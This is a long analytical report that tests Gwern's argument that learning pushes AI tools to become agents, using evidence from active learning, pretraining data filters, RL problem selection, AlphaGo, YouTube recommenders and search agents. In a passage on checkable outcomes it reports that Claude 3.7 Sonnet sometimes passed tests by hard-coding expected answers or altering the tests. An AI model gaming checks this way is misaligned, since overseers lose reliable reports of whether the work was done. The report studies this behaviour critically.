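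Noisy labels are a further problem, because the examples that confuse a network often confuse people too. In a survey by Romberg and colleagues, 37 of the 63 active learning users said hard-to-label cases were an obstacle. These cases also take longer to label, so counting labels can overstate how much work active learning saves. Lüth and colleagues found that the selection method with the best overall accuracy probably also required the most labelling work, because it favoured regions with complicated structures to trace.

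A project could try several methods and keep the best, but this uses up the labels that active learning was meant to save. If testing each of four methods takes 1,000 labels, the comparison could use 4,000. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. Published benchmarks should make such trials unnecessary, but their results conflict. According to *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025), uncertainty methods did best in several large comparisons, while in others different methods did best or nothing consistently beat random choice. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues suspected that the many settings in each experiment caused the disagreement, so they ran more than 4.5 million combinations of settings on 92 datasets, using about 3.6 million hours of processor time. Even the choice of software library made a surprising difference, though the libraries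 were supposed to implement the same methods.

Repeated training raises computing costs, but it may deter people less than it once did. In the survey, 32 of the 63 users said they would accept waiting ten hours or more between batches. Users complained more often about choosing the model and selection method.

### What the scoring rules could choose

The scoring rules in these systems differed, but all had very little freedom. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (Khosravani and Zilles, 2026) describes a recent one. It uses gradients, which give the direction and size of the change an example would make to the network's parameters during training. For each unlabelled example x, the rule takes the network's best guess at the label and calculates the gradient g(x) that this guess would produce. Up to a constant factor, the score is ‖g(x) − ḡ‖, the distance between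 this gradient and ḡ, the average gradient of the labelled examples. A high score suggests that the labelled data do not yet represent examples like x. In experiments, the rule usually did better than choosing by uncertainty and about as well as other standard methods.

A better formula of this kind changes the order of a list, but it cannot add to the list and does not plan past the current batch. In the experiments by Khosravani and Zilles, people also set the batch size and the number of rounds. In most real projects, people even decided when to stop, or stopped because their budget ran out. Of the 33 recent projects in the survey, 13 ended when the money or time ran out, and only four used a stopping rule calculated by the software. Google's process had more parts, including a language model that labelled the first set of ads, but it too could only pick existing ads for experts to judge.

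None of this gave developers a reason to let the software take more kinds of action. If a network chooses photographs poorly, it needs better uncertainty estimates or more varied batches, and being allowed to send emails or buy equipment would not provide them. When Romberg and colleagues asked what would change next, eight respondents expected language models to do some of the labelling, and three expected language-model agents to become part of the process.

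## What does training on fixed text show about the argument?

Language models first gained their general abilities by predicting text they did not choose. This is the strongest evidence against Gwern's learning argument, which implies that a system trained this way should fall behind one that picks its own data. It also counts against his prediction that systems that learn from the results of their actions will outperform any system that learns only from labelled examples. Predicting text is learning from labelled examples, because the next word at each position is the correct answer.

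In the studies of classifiers, well-chosen queries saved money on experts' labels. A language model's developers get labels for free but pay a great deal for the computing power to learn from them. Choosing what the model learns from therefore helps them only if it saves computation or brings in text that their collection lacks.

### An objection from 2016

In a December 2016 Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter called skybrian asked whether the size of existing datasets might matter more than learning from experience. The largest public datasets for machine translation then held two or three million sentences, and Google's own were 100 to 1,000 times as large. A translation app on one phone would never process that much text. Tesla could likewise collect far more driving data from all its cars than any one car could on its own. skybrian expected most learning to happen in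 advance, in large batches, because learning from experience "happens slowly and expensively". Engineers could also compare each new software version with the last before releasing it.

Gwern answered that Tesla was a poor example, since its cars already act in the world and nobody would try to build a driving dataset without them. He also thought that most of Tesla's data would be useless. A few hours of footage can teach a simple network to follow a lane, but another million hours of motorway driving would add almost nothing, because accidents come from rare situations. Google's self-driving team simulated such situations as well as collecting data on the road. Quoting his own essay, he wrote, "You need the right data, not more data". He added that reinforcement learning can also be done in batches, because some of its algorithms can learn from stored records of earlier actions.

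One reply in the thread distinguished acting from learning. A self-driving car acts, but the commenter had seen no reports of cars that improved their driving while on the road. Instead, engineers collected the data and used it to improve the next version. Footage from nine in the morning was unlikely to change how a car should drive at six in the evening, so a company would lose little by updating its software in batches. This is a good answer to the idea that each system must learn from its own actions as it goes. It doesn't answer Gwern's point about rare situations, because someone still has to notice which ones are missing from the data, but engineers can do that, as Google's engineers did.

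Another commenter questioned Gwern's example of an image classifier that searches Google Images for the most informative pictures. The commenter argued that searching the collection could be no more powerful than having all of it from the start. This argument applies the reasoning of Gwern's superset proof in reverse. A learner with the whole collection can ignore any part of it, so it has every option that a searching learner has.

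Like Gwern's proof, this one leaves out costs. Suppose a collection holds a billion pictures, 5,000 of them of snow leopards, and the developers can afford to train on ten million. A random ten million would include about 50 of the snow leopard pictures, while a learner that searched could find all 5,000. If the developers could afford to train on the whole collection, searching would add no new pictures. Gwern made the related point in the thread that training on hundreds of millions of sentences would be too slow and expensive unless the system made some choices about its own training.

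### The intelligence forklift

By 2023, models like GPT were a much better example for the objection than translation apps. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a May 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared intelligence to physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kg for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but an ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than she can. The person and the forklift have that strength together, and the forklift has no goals. Barak thought models like GPT could supply intelligence in the same way. They continue whatever text they receive, and a person can turn almost any problem into text to continue.

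An agent, rather than a person, could direct GPT. Barak noted that developers could make such an agent out of GPT itself by training it further or just by describing an agent in the prompt. Because many agents could use the same underlying model, he expected a world of competing agents rather than a single dominant one, though he added that this might not be any safer.

When asked about Gwern's essay, Barak said he did not disagree that people would build agents and find them useful. He has also written that he doesn't claim tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. He thought it was hard to beat training a model to predict static data, and that reinforcement learning would only adapt the result for particular uses. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had gone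 into prediction.

That figure is dated, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then. It also measures computation, which may be a poor guide to how much each stage contributed. Barak himself says the last 0.1% turned a text predictor into a useful chatbot. But if he was broadly right, agents and tools get most of their intelligence from the same source. Agents might still win customers, as Gwern predicts on economic grounds, without being much more intelligent than the tools they replace.

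The forklift comparison has a weakness, which is that GPT can act like an agent when given a description of one, while a forklift can't. Barak partly acknowledged this when he wrote that GPT can "play one on TV", meaning an agent.

### Agency that comes with the text

Gwern discussed this feature of language models in 2021, in reply to a LessWrong reader who asked how well Karnofsky's 2012 critique had held up. Gwern answered that his own rebuttal still stood, and pointed to military drones. Governments had promised that a human would always authorise a drone's actions, and the promises had not lasted a decade. That example supports his economic argument, because armed forces want drones that can act without waiting for a person, but it has little to do with learning.

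He then said he would now put more emphasis on what GPT-3 had shown about the slippery line between tools and agents. Agency, he wrote, looked like "the default, and difficult to keep from leaking into any system of interesting intelligence". He compared it to security holes in software, which programmers don't have to add on purpose and find hard to keep out.

Models trained on fixed text may pick up goal-directed behavior because people write with goals in mind. A model can better predict the next sentence of a complaint letter if it can work out that the writer wants a refund and what the writer will try next. Jacob Andreas suggested in 2022 that a good predictor of language has to model the goals of whoever produced it. A prompt that describes someone pursuing a goal can then lead the model to produce the plans such a person would write.

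Gwern's 2021 comment keeps his conclusion that tools will not stay tools, but it replaces the learning argument for it. In 2016 he expected tools to lose to agents because systems that learn passively learn less. The 2021 comment relies instead on GPT-3, which learned so much passively that it could imitate an agent. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3, but GPT-3 acquired this ability without choosing its own data.

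"Leaking" could also mean that a model becomes an agent, or only that it gains the ability to behave like one. Training on text gives a model the ability, but a model that prints a plan is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition until a person or a program carries out the plan. To turn it into an agent, a developer only has to add a short program that carries out its answers, as someone could with Scientist AI, instead of training a new system from scratch. This makes it easier for developers to respond to any pressure to build agents, including demand from customers.

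### Who chooses the text?

Developers, not the model being trained, choose the pretraining text. They discard much of what they collect from the web, and they increasingly use other models to decide what to keep. The simplest way to choose is to filter the whole collection once, by a fixed rule, before training begins.

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 ways of selecting text from C4, a collection of web pages containing 184 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The most successful method, Ask-LLM, shows each passage to an existing language model and asks whether it would be informative for training another one. It scores the passage by the probability of the answer "yes" and keeps the passages with the highest scores.

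Every model in the comparison processed 524 billion tokens, so a model given less text repeated it more often. Models made about three passes through the whole of C4, or about 28 through a tenth of it. Even the tenth that Ask-LLM selected gave better results than the full collection. With 60% of C4, a model of 800 million parameters reached the full-data model's performance 70% faster on one set of language tests and 50% faster on a harder set. Sachdeva and colleagues estimated that filtering made the 800-million-parameter model about as good as one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

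Selecting the training text clearly helped here, but the learner did not select it. A separate model scored the passages using a question the researchers had written, and the researchers could have listed all the selected passages before training started. The result supports the idea that data points differ in value, but it gives no reason to let the learner choose its own data.

A filter can also learn its own rule. In Calian, Farquhar and colleagues' *DataRater* (2025), people specify what a model should end up predicting well, and a small rating network learns which text helps. While several language models train, the network gives each passage x in a batch the weight

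w(x) = exp(φ(x)) / Σ exp(φ(x′)),

where φ(x) is the passage's rating and the sum runs over every passage x′ in the batch. Passages with larger weights change the language models more. The method then measures the models' errors on text that the researchers had set aside, calculates how small changes to the rating network would have reduced those errors, and adjusts the network accordingly. Once it has learned, the researchers freeze it and use it to discard low-rated text before training new models.

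How much this helped depended on how clean the text already was:

| Collection | Earlier cleaning | Share discarded | Benefit for models with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Strict | 10% | Minor on average |
| C4 with less cleaning | Moderate | 50% | Considerable |
| The Pile, a large mixed collection | Least | 75% | Considerable |

In the best case, the filter saved 46.6% of the computation needed to match ordinary training, after subtracting the computation used to rate the text. Training the rating network took another 58.4% of the computation for one billion-parameter model. Even with the best saving, a developer would therefore have to train two such models to save computation overall, although training a single much larger model could also be enough.

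Most of the benefit probably came from removing junk text. Low-rated passages included garbled characters, scanning errors, long lists of numbers and private security keys. Simple rules, such as deleting lines that don't end in punctuation, had already removed much of this material from C4. The learned filter could therefore add little there, just as active learning on medical scans had little advantage over a simple instruction to avoid empty background.

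Both filters ignore what the learner already knows. A passage that is useful early in training may be a waste of time later. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, describe a method called JEST that follows the learner's progress. They tested it on models that learn to match images with captions. At each step, JEST draws a large batch of examples and looks for a smaller batch B with a high value of

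s(B) = ℓ(B | θ) − ℓ(B | θ*),

where ℓ is the error, θ is the learner in its current state and θ* is a reference model that has already trained on a smaller, carefully selected dataset.

Suppose the learner has an error of 0.2 on a familiar photo of a dog and the reference model has an error of 0.1. The score is 0.1, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from the photo. If a picture has a nonsense caption, both models might have an error of 5, which gives a score of zero. A clear photo of an unfamiliar bird might give errors of 4 and 1, for a score of 3, so JEST would be more likely to select the bird. Selecting by the learner's error alone would favour the nonsense caption. When Evans and colleagues selected data that way, the gains were smaller and shrank sooner as they discarded more data.

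JEST also scores examples together, since this kind of training compares each image with the other captions in its batch. When it kept the best tenth of each large batch, the learner needed 0.67 billion examples to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. In a larger comparison, JEST needed up to 13 times fewer training steps to match a leading model trained on 40 billion examples. Scoring so many examples takes a lot of computation, but a variant that scored them at low resolution still used about ten times less overall.

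These savings support Gwern's argument more than the fixed filters do, because the learner's own state helped to determine its data. But Evans and colleagues found that the method depended on steering the learner towards the reference model's dataset. People had designed the strict filters that produced that dataset, so they still set the direction of learning. JEST also selects examples only for the next batch, and only from data it has been given. On Gwern's scale of actions, selecting from existing data is far from acting in the outside world.

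Filtering can only select from text that already exists. Calian and colleagues call synthetic data, which models generate, the next frontier because the supply is unlimited. They also warn that it can be biased, repetitive or of poor quality. Unless something checks it, text that a model writes for itself adds no information about the world that the model lacked, though training on it might still help the model use what it knows.

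Checking a model's output can provide information that was not in its original training text. For example, if a model writes a program and a test shows that it fails, the model can learn from that result. The model's own output then helps determine what it learns next, much as in reinforcement learning. Generating data is therefore closer than selecting it to the kind of learning Gwern had in mind.

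### Learning to experiment by reading

A model that learns passively might still be able to choose its own data later. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments.

The simplest test used five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links changed from one episode to the next. An agent had five turns to set variables to values of its choice and see what happened. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

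During training, the agent only imitated records of an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the links between them and chose the best action. In these records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agent new systems in which E depended most strongly on D. The agent ran its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. The agent could not have learned from the records that D affects E, so it must have used the results of its experiments.

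Another test had ten variables, and a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. To find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, Chinchilla had to change objects so that one stood out. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could solve cases where the answer was the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

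This is possible because text contains the results of interventions as well as passive observations. A scientific paper describes what happened when researchers intervened, and its data are still experimental for a reader who didn't run the experiment. The web has many similar records, including accounts of programmers changing their code to find a bug.

The results have clear limits. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had few possible experiments to choose from. In the five-variable test, the expert followed a routine that was easy to copy. The agents also had to intervene during the test itself, because watching alone did not reveal the causal links. Lampinen and colleagues don't consider passive learning as good as active learning, and they expect further training through interaction to produce more reliable strategies.

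A system can apparently learn how to choose experiments without having chosen any of its training data. This weakens Gwern's link between learning well and making choices during training. It doesn't affect his point that some facts are available only to a system that can act or whose users run experiments for it.

### How much pretraining still contributes

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended a view close to Barak's on 22 November 2026. In Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that the many methods behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He measured progress in pretraining by log-perplexity, also called loss:

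L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gives to each correct token xᵢ after seeing the ones before it. A lower value means better prediction.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for that model.

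Progress has been uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 models predicted code from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence that pretraining still had room to improve.

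The acceleration may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Loss figures also don't show how developers chose the training text. Some of the improvement could have come from better filtering or from text generated by other models, so a lower loss may not be purely a gain from passive learning.

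The same figures show how much models can improve without better pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which also gives Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that loss doesn't capture these gains because it measures the model before reinforcement learning has taught it such things as solving science problems and writing code.

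Ivanov estimated the size of those later gains in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on a general index of AI capabilities from its loss after pretraining and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

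Some of that 52% may come from better hand-picked examples and more computing time per answer, rather than from learning from actions. The two parts of the improvement also can't be fully separated, because later training builds on what the model learned from text. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. But for the open models, prediction no longer accounted for nearly all of the improvement, although one might have concluded from Barak's forklift in 2023 that it did.

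## What turned language models into agents?

Language models became agents mainly because people wanted finished work from them and reinforcement learning made them good enough to do it. Choosing data made some of that training more efficient, but developers could have gained that efficiency without letting the models act. Gwern's learning argument gets more support from the choices a model makes during a task, such as what to search for, which file to open or which test to run.

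Gwern's essay gives two earlier examples. The Go program AlphaGo and YouTube's recommendation system both began by predicting, and both improved when developers trained them by reinforcement learning.

### AlphaGo and self-play

AlphaGo started by imitating people. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, and the copy eventually beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

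Self-play also supplied better data for another network, which estimated who was winning. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

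A later program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compares it with a network of the same design trained on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

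This is strong evidence for Gwern's claim that systems that act and learn from the results can outperform systems that learn only from labelled examples. It is weaker evidence that systems benefit from choosing their training data. AlphaGo Zero's moves determined which positions it encountered, but it picked those moves to win rather than to learn. It then trained on a random sample of positions from its recent games, without trying to find the most informative ones.

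Self-play also didn't quickly fill every gap in human game records. One example is ladders, long capturing sequences that a good player won't start when they are bound to fail. AlphaGo Zero learned to understand them surprisingly late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

During training, AlphaGo acted only by making moves in simulated games, which required few resources and could not hurt anyone. The finished program could have worked as a tool, displaying its best move for a person to play, even though it had learned by acting.

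### YouTube's recommendations

YouTube's system had much less control over its data. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that picks from millions of videos and learns from a reward based on things like clicks and viewing time over the following 4 to 10 hours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the program the cleanest public example of its kind, but notes that it was only part of the recommender. It was one of many programs that suggested videos, and a separate model ranked the suggestions before users saw them.

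DeepMind could simulate Go exactly, but YouTube had no realistic way to simulate its users, and recommending videos at random would have annoyed them. The program therefore learned mostly from records of what earlier versions and other systems had recommended. These records overrepresented the videos those systems preferred. To correct for this, training multiplied the weight of each recorded recommendation by

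π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would recommend video a to a user in state s, and β(a | s) is the probability that the older systems would have done so. If the new policy would recommend a video 10% of the time and the older systems did so 2% of the time, each record of that video counted five times as much.

Chen and colleagues also measured what the program gained from exploring. For 5% of users, it drew some recommendations at random from a list of promising videos. A model trained partly on data from these users raised viewing time by 0.07% compared with one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Changing the training objective to account for users seeing several recommendations at once had a larger effect, raising viewing time by 0.85%. Chen and colleagues expected exploration to help more once it covered all users.

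YouTube has since deployed a model that is closer to a predictor. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google's language model Gemini to predict, from past records, which video a user clicked next. Adding its suggestions raised the click rate by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for short ones, compared with adding the same number of suggestions from the best existing model. This suggests that YouTube's move away from prediction was less decisive than Gwern's essay implies. It doesn't show that prediction beats reinforcement learning, because PLUM also has a much larger neural network and favours training examples that score well on a hand-designed reward.

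### Choosing which problems to practise on

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, mostly with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then gives each attempt the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

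where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the successes and less likely to produce answers like the failures.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability of this as

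pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the results are:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts have the same result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The figures are the same for success rates of 50%, 25%, 5% and 1%. A model therefore learns little from problems it almost always or almost never solves, and which problems those are changes as it improves.

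A simple remedy is to let the model try each problem and discard the ones that teach it nothing. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. The researchers tested a model with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Basic GRPO brought its score to 30, several other changes raised it to 42, and discarding the uninformative problems raised it to 50. They added this change last, so the eight-point gain may partly depend on the earlier ones.

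Discarding problems after trying them wastes the attempts. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs about ten attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure, and results reported only in training steps leave these attempts out. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that on hard problems, this filtering mainly teaches the model to avoid its own wrong answers and does less to reinforce its rare correct ones.

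*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so problems the model solves half the time rank highest. In most experiments, the model tried four times as many problems as it needed, making eight attempts at each, and trained on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). Across five comparisons, ordinary training took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps to reach its best accuracy as training with selection took to match it. Selection also raised the final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. In one of the smaller set-ups, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so cutting the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 would roughly halve the training time.

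Goldilocks RL avoids most of the wasted attempts by predicting which problems will give mixed results. A small language model predicts how much the rewards will vary on each candidate problem and learns from the results as training goes on. With a collection of more than three million problems, five models matched ordinary training on the same hardware in 28% to 64% fewer steps. An earlier method, which predicted the success rate and picked problems near a target difficulty, ended with worse results than ordinary training for four of the five models.

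Apart from a few random picks, this is the active learning loop from the beginning of the report, with the small model's prediction as the acquisition function. It works better here than it did for image classifiers, which could only use their own uncertainty to choose examples. A reasoning model can try a problem several times and have a program check the answers, which directly measures how hard the problem is for that model.

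A model can also invent its own problems. In Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, one language model both writes short programming puzzles and solves them. A puzzle might show a program and its output and ask for an input that produces that output. The system checks the answer by running the program. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so writing one that it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. Trained without human-written problems, a model with seven billion parameters improved by an average of about 10 percentage points on coding and mathematics tests.

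Absolute Zero comes closest to the learner Gwern described, because it writes its own puzzles instead of choosing from a fixed list. But its developers decided what form the puzzles could take and how to reward them, and its only actions were writing and solving small programs. The trained model, like those in the selection experiments, still only answers questions, so developers could get the benefits of choosing training problems without building an agent.

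### Architecture search and learned optimisers

Gwern also expected programs to make better choices than people about how to design and train neural networks. His essay quotes François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who suspected in January 2019 that within ten years automated search would entirely replace the many tricks researchers had devised for designing and training networks.

Architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, tests them and learns from the results, made early progress. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used 800 graphics processors to train 12,800 candidate networks this way. Similar methods later helped produce efficient image classifiers, including EfficientNet in 2019. But human researchers created the transformer, the standard design for language models, in 2017, and PLUM still uses it.

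Learned optimisers have had even less influence. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters, and a learned optimiser is a neural network that makes those changes. Google researchers used about 4,000 processor-months to train one called VeLO, released in 2022. Yet the DAPO system used AdamW, a hand-designed formula, with a fixed basic step size after a short warm-up. For PLUM's scaling experiments, the engineers tested step sizes on one model and used their "best guess" for larger and smaller ones.

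Searching over a few settings is common, and Mahrooghi and colleagues did this for the step size and batch size of every model they trained. But letting a program design the whole network or optimiser has not become standard for language models. A likely reason is that testing a design properly means training a large model, which is expensive, while a good design from a human researcher can serve every developer for years. Language models that write and test training code could still make Chollet's prediction come true by its deadline of January 2029.

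### Demand for finished work

People began turning language models into agents before reinforcement learning had made the models good at acting as agents. Readers of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* were already discussing agents in the style of LangChain, software that connects a language model to other programs, in 2023. One also mentioned PaLM-SayCan, a Google system in which a language model helped to choose a robot's next step. People built these connections because they wanted the model to do things. The benefits of active learning can't explain their choice, because connecting a model to other software doesn't improve what the model has learned.

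Developers have given the same reason. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects several of their statements. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described agents that use a computer to "get stuff done for you". In July 2025 two OpenAI researchers said they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, and one of them described this as automating their own job.

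These statements are partly advertising, and Yudkowsky and Soares selected them to support their own argument. Still, they fit Gwern's economic argument well. They are about labour, and none includes the claim that a model has to act to become more intelligent.

However, demand cannot explain why agents became so much more capable, since customers would have liked a reliable agent in 2023 too. Reliability was hard to achieve partly because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that cannot recover from mistakes will finish about 36% of 20-step tasks if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Developers had to make models more accurate at each step, or better at detecting and fixing their mistakes.

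### Checkable outcomes and longer reasoning

*DAPO* calls reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes the central technique behind language models that reason at length, and credits it with teaching them to check and refine their own work. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from near zero to 50%. The system allowed up to 20,480 tokens per answer and penalised answers that approached the limit, which shows how much the model reasoned before giving its final answer.

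Longer reasoning is therefore hard to treat as a separate cause, since reinforcement learning taught the models to use it. But extra thinking can matter a lot by itself. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move and 3,055 when it played its network's first choice. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

A model that reasons for longer can still be a tool if it only prints an answer. But longer reasoning makes a model more useful as an agent, because it helps the model plan a sequence of steps and change the plan when a step fails.

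Training on checkable outcomes is more closely connected to agency when the task involves acting. A developer can give a model a faulty program, let it edit the files, and reward it if the program then passes a set of tests. The model has to practise acting because the reward depends on its edits. Here Gwern was right that a system can learn from the results of its own actions what it would struggle to learn from examples alone. But the developer chose this training because it wanted a model that could repair software. A developer that wanted only a mathematics tool could use the same method with written problems.

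*Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further, arguing that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not developers intend it. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, occasionally passed software tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests instead of writing a general solution. This is a good reason to worry about rewarding a model for passing a check, because the model may learn to pass it in ways nobody wanted. But the example shows a model pursuing a result within one task, which falls short of having an aim that lasts across tasks.

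### Gathering information during a task

Choosing training data and choosing information during a task are easy to confuse because one system can do both. *DSPO* (2025) describes how to train a language model that searches for information while it answers a question. Like DAPO, it discards questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The developers wrote this filter, which determines what the model learns from. The model itself chooses what to search for, and it continues to do so after training, when the filter is no longer used.

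A test that OpenAI published in April 2025, called BrowseComp, gives some idea of how much searching can help. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find online. OpenAI reported these results for its own systems:

| System | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without web access | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, with web access | 1.9% |
| o1, a reasoning model without web access | 9.9% |
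| Deep research, a reasoning model trained to search the web | 51.5% |

Web access alone helped GPT-4o very little. The reasoning model did better without web access, and deep research, which combined reasoning with training in how to search, did far better than either. The comparison can't cleanly separate these effects, because the models differed in other ways and OpenAI had trained deep research on similar tasks. But a system limited to what it already knew would have had little chance on most of these questions, however well it reasoned.

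This is the best evidence from language models for Gwern's learning argument. He claimed that a system able to act would be better than a tool even at the tool's own job, answering questions, and on BrowseComp it was. Each page a model reads can change what it should look for next, as each answer does in binary search. A person could run the searches and paste in the pages, but a difficult question might take dozens of searches, and the model would have to wait for the person each time.

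This supports only a limited kind of agency, though. Searching the web or opening a file could be on Karnofsky's list of approved ways for a tool to fetch data. Running a program to test it goes further, since the program might delete files or contact other computers, but developers can confine it to an isolated machine. A model with these abilities can learn a lot about its task and then report to a person, who decides what to do.

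People who let a model send emails or change a company's live software mostly want the email sent or the software fixed, not the information the model might get back. Gwern's economic argument therefore explains these wider powers better than his learning argument.

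## Have machines that choose scientific experiments become agents?

Machines have chosen scientific experiments for more than twenty years, and most of them still work towards goals that people set and choose from options that people listed. Scientific systems that set more of their own direction arrived only with language models, which developers had built for other reasons. This is a problem for Gwern's learning argument, because choosing data has helped far more in laboratories than it did with classifiers of photographs and text. If that benefit turned tools into agents, laboratory systems should have become agents first.

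### The Robot Scientist

The "robot scientist" that Settles used as an example investigated what genes do in baker's yeast. Biologists can obtain yeast strains that each lack one gene. If a strain stops growing on a basic food but recovers when someone adds a certain chemical, the missing gene probably helped make that chemical.

King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, explain how the machine chose its experiments. The researchers first wrote a logical model of about ten reactions, through which yeast makes three amino acids. A program then listed hypotheses that fitted the results so far, each linking a gene to one reaction. To choose the next test t, it looked for the lowest value of

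C(t) + C̄[p(t)J(yes) + (1 − p(t))J(no)],

where C(t) is the price of the test, C̄ is the average price of the remaining tests and p(t) is the probability that the yeast grows. J estimates how many more tests the program would need after each result. It is

J = −Σ p(h)⌊log₂ p(h)⌋,

where p(h) is the probability of each surviving hypothesis and the brackets mean rounding down. Without the rounding, J would be the entropy of the hypotheses.

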